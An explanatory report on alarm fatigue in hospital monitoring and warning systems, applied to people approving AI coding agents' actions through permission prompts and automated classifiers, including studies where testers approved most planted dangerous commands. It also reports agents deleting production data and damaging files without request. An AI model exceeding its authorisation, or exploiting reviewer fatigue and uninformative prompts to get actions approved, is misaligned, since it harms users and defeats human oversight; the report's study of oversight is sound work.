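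In San Francisco, 13% of the alarms for ventricular tachycardia were true. Two-thirds of the true alarms came from one patient, whose implanted device was already ending each episode. Of the other 168 true alarms, only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which published guidelines call for treatment. Those 12 were all life-threatening, but they made up only 0.3% of all the ventricular tachycardia alarms. A monitor that waited 30 seconds before sounding would have avoided nearly all the other alarms, but it would also have delayed the response to every cardiac arrest.

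The number of alarms also depends on which patients are monitored. An older database recorded 48 alarms per bed per day, about a quarter of the San Francisco figure, but it covered only patients with a pressure line in an artery. Drew and colleagues point out that such patients are usually sedated. Patients who are awake move around, and brushing their teeth can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous heart rhythm.

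### Filming nurses as they respond

Bonafide and colleagues studied whether nurses respond more slowly after many non-actionable alarms. They placed up to six cameras in the rooms of 40 children and recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child in the previous two hours.

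| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 17.8 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 22.4 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 28.4 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 57.6 minutes |

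In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more such alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but a quarter of responses took almost an hour or longer.

These differences are large, but they don't show that the earlier alarms caused the delays. The sample was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was. A nurse who has just seen a restless child kick off a sensor five times has a good reason not to hurry when the alarm sounds again. The most extreme intensive care group had only 27 alarms, which may have come from very few children.

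The same team later filmed 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, so this larger study, which had enough data to adjust for several influences at once, did not confirm the main result of the smaller one.

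Fatigue might still build up over months instead of hours. Nurses with at least a year's experience took a median of 8.8 minutes to respond, compared with 4.4 minutes for newer nurses. Years of useless alarms may have made the experienced nurses slower to react, or they may have learned which alarms could wait.

The hospital's summary, CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, is more reassuring. Nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, which suggests they were good at predicting which alarms mattered. But if the team used its 2015 definition, an alarm could count as actionable because a nurse had intervened. If a nurse responded slowly, the child might recover first and need no intervention, and the alarm would then count as non-actionable. Some of the difference in response time between actionable and non-actionable alarms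 could therefore come from how they were classified.

### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010, a hospital patient died after a series of alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Drew and colleagues quote the federal investigators, who called this "indicative of *alarm fatigue* which contributed to the patient's death".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received 566 reports of alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2008, according to HCPLive's *Growing alarm over alarm fatigue in hospitals*. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received 98 reports of alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. According to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, 80 of those patients died and 13 permanently lost some bodily function. The Joint Commission (2013) cited both the FDA's database and its own when it warned hospitals about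 alarm safety.

Neither total is a count of deaths from alarm fatigue. In many of the FDA's cases, staff did not know how the monitor worked or had not checked whether its alarms were on. In the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, a state safety agency broke down 35 alarm-related deaths between June 2004 and December 2010. Fourteen involved equipment that staff had not connected to the patient. Only ten obviously fit alarm fatigue, six because staff responded inadequately and four because somebody had silenced the alarm. Even in those ten, staff may have been busy with other patients.

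A Boston Globe investigation, which the Massachusetts Nurses Association (2011) reprinted, searched specifically for failures to respond. It found at least 11 deaths in Massachusetts since 2005 linked to a missing or inadequate response to heart monitors. In one case, somebody silenced an alarm about a loose electrode but did not reattach the electrode.

These figures could all be too low, because hospitals under-report alarm-related events. They also don't include the number of patients whom alarms saved, so they can't show whether hospitals would be safer with fewer alarms.

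Some of the trouble may come from monitors that are hard to use. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021) gave 30 intensive care nurses 40 routine tasks on a type of monitor they used at work. Half could not troubleshoot a false heart alarm. A nurse who doesn't know how to correct the cause may silence the sound instead, which an investigator can mistake for fatigue. But most could adjust alarm limits (27 of the 30 successfully set a patient's blood pressure limits), so poor design probably doesn't explain why so many limits stay at the hospital's standard setting.

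### Three explanations for slow responses

The term "alarm fatigue" usually suggests desensitisation, where people react less to a sound after hearing it repeatedly. If this were the main cause, nurses should react more weakly to alarms in general, including urgent ones, and the effect should grow with exposure.

Nurses may instead be rationally discounting unreliable alarms. If so, they weigh how likely an alarm is to be real, and how bad it would be to ignore it, against the value of the work it would interrupt. We would then expect them to respond slowly to alarms that are usually harmless but still run to those that could mean a cardiac arrest.

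Workload is a simpler explanation. A nurse who is giving medicine to one patient can't be in another patient's room, however alert they are. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) points out that intensive care nurses often face several patients' alarms at once and have to choose between them. This would make delays grow with the number of alarms even if every alarm were real.

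The 2017 recordings provide good evidence that workload slows responses. The median response took 3.5 minutes when a nurse had one patient and 10.6 minutes when a nurse had more than two. If only one alarm in 235 needs action, a nurse who spends two minutes on every alarm will do almost eight hours of checks for each one that does. Paine and colleagues report that in an earlier study by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients in the top quarter for total alarms, and 45.4 seconds for those in the bottom quarter. The number of *false* alarms had no detectable link with response time.

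Other results from 2017 fit discounting better.

| Situation | Median response | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| The child had already had an alarm that needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes otherwise |
| The child had complex medical needs | 5.3 minutes | 11.1 minutes otherwise |
| No family member was in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

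An alarm adds less information when a parent is at the bedside, because the parent can call for help. A general loss of sensitivity also doesn't easily explain the response to lethal rhythm alarms. These alarms can be just as unreliable as others, and all five critical rhythm alarms in the team's 2015 recordings were false. The nurses seem to have hurried because a real lethal rhythm would have been so serious. That response is consistent with the cost rule for cases where a miss does enormous harm.

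Newborn intensive care shows a similar pattern. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten infants in a Dutch hospital for almost 2,400 hours. When the nurse was outside the room, only 26% of critical alarms brought a nurse in within 90 seconds. Nurses were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to chronically ill ones. In a survey, the nurses didn't feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, which is some evidence against workload as the main cause there. The low response rate also looks less worrying because half of the low-oxygen alarms ended within ten seconds, so a nurse who glanced at a handheld display could often see that the infant had recovered.

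*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses relied on clinical details and context when deciding how to respond to alarms, and judged an intervention necessary in only 7% of the responses observed. For *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024), Lu, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses in Taiwan. One said that "if the alarm rings too often, you might ignore it but reset it later", and added that an alarm that kept ringing after the adjustment might mean something was wrong.

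Desensitisation has less direct support. In the 2017 data, response times got slightly longer with each hour of a shift, but tiredness or accumulated work could also cause that. Hospital recordings can't fully separate the three causes, because a very ill patient tends to produce more alarms, more work and more reasons to interpret each alarm in context.

### What laboratory experiments add

Laboratory experiments can vary an alarm's reliability while giving everyone the same work. Bonafide and colleagues cite two experiments from 1995 as evidence that when many alarms are false, people quickly learn to ignore them or respond more slowly. In one, Getty and colleagues varied the precision of a warning and measured response times. In the other, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found that most people matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If they expected a quarter of alarms to be true,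 they responded to about a quarter.

This behaviour, called probability matching, resembles discounting but isn't fully rational. Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, the participant can't tell which ones, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A participant who ignored every alarm would be right 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for one who responded to a random quarter of them. If ignoring a real alarm were much worse than checking a false one, it would be best to check them all.

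Probability matching could cause a reviewer to stop fewer threats when a detector is made more sensitive. At the original threshold of the invented detector described earlier, 16 of the 65 alarms were true, or about 25%. A reviewer who responded to a random 25% of the alarms would stop about four threats. At the lower threshold, 19 of the 215 alarms were true, or about 9%, so a reviewer who responded to a random 9% would stop fewer than two.

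Most real reviewers can do better than choosing at random, so the loss should usually be smaller. But catching 19 threats instead of 16 helps only if reviewers remain at least 84% as likely to act on a real alarm as they were before. If they used to act on every real alarm, the benefit disappears once they ignore about one in six.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared false alarms with misses in a 2007 article, *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Students steered a target on a screen while an automated aid monitored a second system for faults. One version of the aid was prone to false alarms and another to misses. The researchers distinguished compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent).

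Misses mainly reduced reliance, so participants checked the second system themselves more often. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and they harmed overall performance more than misses did. This doesn't show that false alarms are generally worse, because a missed fault in the simulation only lowered a student's performance, whereas a missed cardiac arrest can kill. The experiment does show that false alarms can also make people stop trusting the system when it is silent and divide their attention more.

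### Air traffic controllers and tornado warnings

Experienced professionals don't always respond badly to frequent false alarms. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens and colleagues studied recorded alerts that warned controllers at American control centres that two aircraft might come too close together. Many alerts were false, and the share differed between centres, so the researchers could look for a "cry wolf" effect where false alerts were most common.

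Researchers found little sign of alarm fatigue among air traffic controllers. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real ones or that these controllers reacted more slowly. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

These controllers could see the aircraft on their screens, so they could dismiss a false alert at a glance and notice many conflicts without any alert. By contrast, on the ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, a nurse outside the room received a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor", and had to walk to the room to check on the child. A person overseeing an AI agent could be in either position, depending on whether the alert includes enough of the agent's work to judge the alert quickly.

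The air traffic result comes from comparing centres that may have differed in other ways, and controllers miss real conflicts so rarely that a small effect would be hard to detect. The result is still strong evidence that a high share of false alarms does not inevitably make people ignore real ones.

Evidence from tornado warnings suggests the opposite. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, also published in 2009, Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States using the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado (one minus precision). Tornadoes killed and injured more people where this ratio was higher, even after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they struck.

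Discounting is a much more plausible explanation than workload or a dulled reaction to constant noise, which are unlikely because a household hears only occasional tornado warnings. A family that has sheltered several times for nothing may wait to see the tornado, and by then it may be too late. But Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and did not observe who took shelter. Areas with more false warnings could also have weaker housing or worse access to shelters, and the adjustments may not have fully accounted for these differences.

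These findings suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people can't easily check an alarm and have no other way to see the danger. Even a few false warnings may change what people do.

### The state of the causal evidence in 2026

Hospital monitors still produce far more alarms than staff can use. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, published in March 2026, recorded 565,413 alarms from oxygen and pulse monitors in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Many probably needed no action, but duration alone can't establish that, because an alarm can also be short when a nurse responds quickly.

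Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin developed a validated questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in staff. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) used it to survey 70 nurses at a German university hospital. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. Fatigue could still accumulate with exposure, because the comparison covered only about 58 nurses, too few to reveal a modest difference, and those who found the alarms hardest to bear may already have cut their hours.

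The evidence that people respond less to unreliable alarms is fairly strong, because laboratory experiments have produced the effect by changing reliability alone. The evidence that this happens on hospital wards, and that patients die as a result, is weaker. By April 2015, Paine and colleagues had found only two small observational studies linking the number of alarms to nurses' response times. A larger study by one of those two research teams did not find the same link with recent non-actionable alarms.

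Several hospitals have since cut alarms considerably, which makes a direct test possible. But Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms lessens fatigue or improves responses. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning some units to quieter settings, then comparing how quickly nurses in all the units respond to the serious alarms that both settings would raise.

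## People approving the actions of AI agents

Many coding agents ask their user for permission before they run a command or change a file. Each request is like an alarm from a very sensitive detector, because it interrupts the user and the proposed action is nearly always harmless. Permission prompts are much easier to study than hospital alarms, since researchers can show people a dangerous request without putting anyone at risk.

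### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code and published a study of how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

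The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures in this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

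If either the testers or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so their misses overlapped, as those of two AI models often do.

If the classifier had only raised alarms and left the decision to the testers, and they had decided as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137 commands. They might well have considered a rare warning more carefully than one prompt among dozens, but the study did not test that.

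Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code. It reports that business customers using auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). The test may also have suited its classifier, which checks whether the user authorised an action, because a swapped-in command probably has little to do with what the user asked for. The classifier did worse in the earlier tests on actions that went beyond a user's request, missing 17% in Anthropic's own test and 54% in the one by Yang, Zhou and colleagues.

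Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this study, and a tester could have caught every dangerous command by rejecting every prompt. However, auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test, so it is unlikely to have caught 89% of dangerous commands by blocking nearly everything.

### How much of the failure was fatigue

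Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the pattern that alarm fatigue should produce.

Even so, fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands from the start. If all 1,053 had kept up that early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. The difference of 36 is only 4% of the 910 commands they let through. After 50 prompts, they missed about 95 of every 100 dangerous commands, but they would have missed about 83 of those even at the early rate.

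The testers may have arrived with habits from approving thousands of prompts at work, and the early rate would already reflect those habits. The decline could also partly reflect differences between testers, because people who click quickly may reach 50 prompts more often and Anthropic did not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

Low stakes could explain much of the early failure. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a project had been deleted. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary users would miss as much, although people who know they are in an evaluation might be unusually careful.

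However, higher stakes don't seem to guarantee closer review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of seven types of action. These are self-reports, and the 65 developers may have had other safeguards.

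The testers may also have missed dangerous commands because the commands were rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors are especially likely to miss targets that seldom appear. Each tester saw only one dangerous command in a session. Real users probably see them even less often, so they could be worse than the testers at catching them.

People did much better in an experiment where unwanted actions were common and easy to understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Each prompt described the action in plain language. The 34 participants who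 had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task, more than four times the share in Anthropic's study.

Some of the remaining approvals were probably not mistakes. Thirty of the 34 allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked about 68%.

For a second group, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, and participants reviewed only the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The share of prompts that concerned overreach therefore rose from 39% to 70%, yet participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreaching actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting them to ten may have relieved little fatigue. But the result suggests that people don't necessarily respond better when a detector becomes more precise, especially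 if nobody tells them that it has.

Yan let a third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and the group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of its overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk by asking to see each case. This comparison is weaker than the one between the first two groups because Yan did not randomly assign some of the third group's members, and they saw different prompts depending on their rules.

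### What a permission prompt shows

An alert reviewer can still approve a dangerous command if the approval prompt leaves out the fact that makes it dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same short command in two projects, but it is harmless in one and harmful in the other, so a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which is which.

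*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 59 papers and 21 production systems and found that most approval prompts in use display a raw command on a single line. Some only ask whether to allow "this action", without describing it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative; a few reports were in both groups. For example, one prompt asked for permission to run a setup script without showing the code inside it. The paper collected only reports of damage, so it can't be used to estimate how often prompts prevented it.

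The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its other actions without close review, such as the commands it runs while writing the code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did so, and the difference was not statistically significant.

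Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what an agent has changed in a file, less often approved actions without close review for four of the seven types of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. This link remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear of and how many actions they approve.

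All these shares could be too low, because survey respondents can't report lapses they didn't notice. In a study of 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users often didn't notice when their oversight lapsed.

Some quick approvals are reasonable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions about whether to approve an action depended on its risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. Nurses similarly hurry to a possible cardiac arrest but not to a loose sensor. A developer who approves everything in a disposable test environment may be choosing sensibly, and Anthropic's testers could have reasoned the same way.

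### Approval rates and allow-rules

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, but the approval rate alone can't show that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. Users reject about 30 in 1,000, and presumably reject many of those because they want something done differently.

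Anthropic contrasts this with the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, 39% of which users reject. These rejections show that people do object when they have something readable to judge. But a plan can be unsuitable in many ways without being dangerous, so users might reject far more plans than commands even if they examined both with equal care.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts intolerable. An allow-rule lets matching commands run without a prompt, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing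 by about five percentage points every five weeks.

62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. A user who has done this isn't prompted, and so has no chance to reject a dangerous command before it runs. Plant operators who bypass a safety system after too many spurious trips lose protection in the same way. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules while it is running, so the classifier can check the commands those rules would have let through.

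Users who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users auto-approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching for trouble can work when an agent goes wrong gradually, but it is much less useful against a command that wipes a database in a second.

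Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

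Unlike the tester study, this comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different kinds of task in each mode. The flagging could also distort the comparison. If some auto mode sessions entered the sample because the classifier had blocked something dangerous, they would lower the percentage without showing that the remaining sessions were any safer.

Developers are now taking most of these decisions away from users. OpenAI says Codex sessions with automatic review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

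Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In its earlier account of auto mode, it called the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

The tester study measured how people review commands on average, not how well a careful engineer can review them, so it doesn't contradict that advice.

### When more alarms stop fewer threats

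If a person has to act on an alarm before anything happens, the share of threats stopped is the detection rate multiplied by the reviewer's response, meaning the share of real alarms on which the reviewer acts correctly:

threats stopped = detection rate × response

Suppose a monitor detects 80% of threats and its reviewer responds correctly to 90% of the real alarms. Together they stop 72% of threats. The operator then lowers the alarm threshold, which raises detection to 95%, but the additional false alarms lead the reviewer to respond correctly to only 50% of the real ones. Together they now stop 47.5% of threats. The share of threats that get through has risen from 28% to 52.5%, even though the share the monitor misses has fallen from 20% to 5%.

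The change would break even at a response of 72 / 95, or about 76%. A detector that already catches 80% of threats can improve by at most a quarter, so even a perfect upgrade would not make up for losing more than a fifth of the response. If the detector catches only 40%, detection could double, and the response could then fall by almost half without leaving the operator worse off.

A fall from 90% to 50% is a relative drop of 44%, which is not extreme. In Anthropic's study, the testers' response fell by about 70% between the start of a session and the fiftieth prompt, although it started from a far lower level.

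Limited time alone can cause such a fall. The invented detector from earlier monitors 1,000 actions a day, 20 of which are threats. Suppose its reviewer has time to examine 120 alarms a day properly, but can't tell in advance which alarms deserve attention. The reviewer catches 90% of the threats among those 120 and approves the other flagged actions without reading them.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Alarms a day | Response | Threats stopped |
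|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56% | 21 | 90% | 51% |
| 5% | 80% | 65 | 90% | 72% |
| 10.4% | 89% | 120 | 90% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | 215 | 50% | 48% |
| 50% | 99% | 510 | 21% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 11% | 11% |

The best threshold produces as many alarms as the reviewer has time to check. Up to that point, extra alarms reveal more threats. Beyond it, each weak alarm takes time away from a stronger one. Asking the reviewer about every action, as manual approval nearly does, gives the worst result in the table.

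The result depends on how the reviewer chooses which alarms to check. If the reviewer could check the 120 most suspicious alarms first, lowering the threshold further would do no harm, and the system would still stop 80% of threats. A user who has to answer each prompt before the agent can continue can't do this.

The result also depends on whether the system blocks or allows actions whose alarms nobody reads. If it blocked them, it would stop about 90% of threats at the 20% false-alarm rate, but it would also block about 87 harmless actions a day.

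*Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that reviewers tire. In its mathematical model, a growing queue makes each minute of attention more valuable, so reviewers pass more moderately risky drafts without reading them. When risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and reviewers become less willing to check a draft at any given level of risk. An operator could therefore see reviewers respond less during an attack even if they were all fresh and behaving sensibly.

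Some experimental evidence supports having people review only selected cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison in which this approach caught about 15% more covert misbehaviour than having people oversee everything, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This was a single comparison at one threshold, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other systems.

### Turan's simulation

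*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates the same trade-off for a coding agent, using 125 actions, many chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. An automated guard scores each action's risk using fixed rules and a language model, then sends every action that scores above a threshold to a person.

The simulated reviewer is perfect at first and then tires. If ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of a correct decision is:

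r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 cases. Accuracy then falls by two percentage points with each further case until it levels off after 65 cases, when the reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
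|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, escalating every action was worse than escalating about two-thirds of them at every capacity tried. The simulation isn't evidence that people behave this way, because, as Turan says, the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the reviewer never tired, escalating more actions would never let more threats through, so escalating everything would stop the most.

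The best escalation rates in Turan's study are also much higher than most operators should expect, because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by his own labels. With a capacity of ten, the best policy still sent about 80 actions to the reviewer, since even an exhausted reviewer stops one threat in five, while unreviewed threats all get through. When nearly all actions are harmless, most escalations tire the reviewer without stopping a threat. In the invented system above, where one action in 50 is a threat, the best share to escalate was 12%.

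The labels are debatable. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 of the 125 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45, so some of the dangerous actions that get through in the simulation are dangerous only by a cautious reviewer's standards.

Turan claims no new mechanism and credits earlier models. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits how many cases each expert can take but treats an expert's error rate as fixed. It tests the method on fraud detection. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets a person's accuracy change with workload. Its software decides whether an AI or a person should classify each image, based partly on how many the person has already done.

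In that model, the person's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. If real reviewers also need to warm up, an operator could send them too few cases as well as too many. The software outperformed methods that assume constant accuracy, but it was tested only with simulated experts, whose accuracy varied in the way it was designed to handle.

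Floods of alarms can also be deliberate.

Operators could measure how their own reviewers respond to more alarms instead of assuming it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends planting known failures among the requests that reviewers see and counting how many they catch. It also suggests comparing reviewers' decisions under their usual load with what people find in the same cases when they have enough time. Sending reviewers fewer alarms should help if they miss a threat only under load, but they probably need more information or training if they miss it even with plenty of time.

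## Cutting false alarms without letting threats back in

An operator can always cut false alarms by raising the threshold, but more real threats will then pass without an alarm. The US National Weather Service appears to have made this trade with tornado warnings. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) found that forecasters seemed to emphasize avoiding false alarms more from about 2012. The share of warnings with no tornado fell, but so did the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance. Both measures had improved in earlier decades, which suggests that forecasters got better at telling which storms would produce tornadoes before 2012, and raised their threshold for warning after that.

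The change may still have saved lives. Simmons and Sutter found more casualties where more warnings were false, so people may be more willing to shelter when they trust the warnings. But if detection fell, in a hypothetical case, from 75% to 60%, the share of people who act on a warning would have to rise by a quarter to keep the same number safe.

### Quieter hospital monitors

*Boston Medical Center Reduces Cardiac Unit Alarms by 89%*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the hospital cut audible alarms on a cardiac unit from an average of 87,823 a week and attributed no adverse events to the changes. Whalen and colleagues published the results in 2014. Staff widened the standard heart-rate limits and adjusted settings for individual patients. They also made some alarms more prominent, moving heart-rate alarms from warning to crisis level and adding a sound for atrial fibrillation,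 an irregular heart rhythm.

The hospital then extended the new settings to all 310 monitored beds on its medical and surgical wards, and alarms fell by 60% overall, ECRI reports. During this work, staff noticed that two crisis alarms were both sounding for a fast heartbeat. They moved one to the lowest alert level but kept it in the record, which cut crisis alarms by 41%.

Silencing a duplicate alarm should cause no misses as long as the other alarm still sounds whenever the silenced one would have. However, nurses in Boston can raise a patient's upper heart-rate limit if a second nurse agrees. After such a change, a moderately fast heartbeat might have triggered only the silenced alarm.

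The evidence that these changes did no harm is weak. The hospital told ECRI that these units had had no incident reports or "code blue" calls (emergency calls, usually for a cardiac arrest) since the pilot. With 310 monitored beds, a few patients would probably have a cardiac arrest eventually, however good the alarms were. So the hospital may have meant only emergencies linked to the new settings, which would be counted only if someone noticed the link and reported it.

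A randomised trial in Paine and colleagues' review did find harm. Lowering the limit for blood oxygen alarms from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but significantly more patients had episodes of truly low oxygen, probably because a nurse who hears an alarm at 90% can often help before the level drops further. The researchers estimated that waiting 15 seconds before sounding an alarm would have cut alarms by about as much as the lower limit, but it would also have delayed warnings of sudden, severe drops in oxygen.

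Delays work because many alarms are for brief dips. In *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, Lansdowne, Strauss and Scully (2016) simulated different settings on the oxygen records of 962 patients. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%. The share of alarms for dips that ended within a minute fell from 71% to 27%.

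| | 90% limit, 15-second delay | 88% limit, 25-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Dips that ended within a minute | 71 | 10 |
| Longer dips | 29 | 28 |
| All alarms | 100 | 38 |

Almost all the alarms that disappeared were for short dips. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers timed each dip from whichever limit was in force. Every remaining alarm would also have sounded at least ten seconds later, and a simulation can't show whether that delay would have harmed any patient.

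Larger reductions can come from limits that few doctors would accept. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that alarms for a slow heartbeat could fall by up to 97% with a ten-second delay and a limit of 35 beats a minute instead of 40. On average, anaesthetists in an earlier survey considered 48 a reasonable limit.

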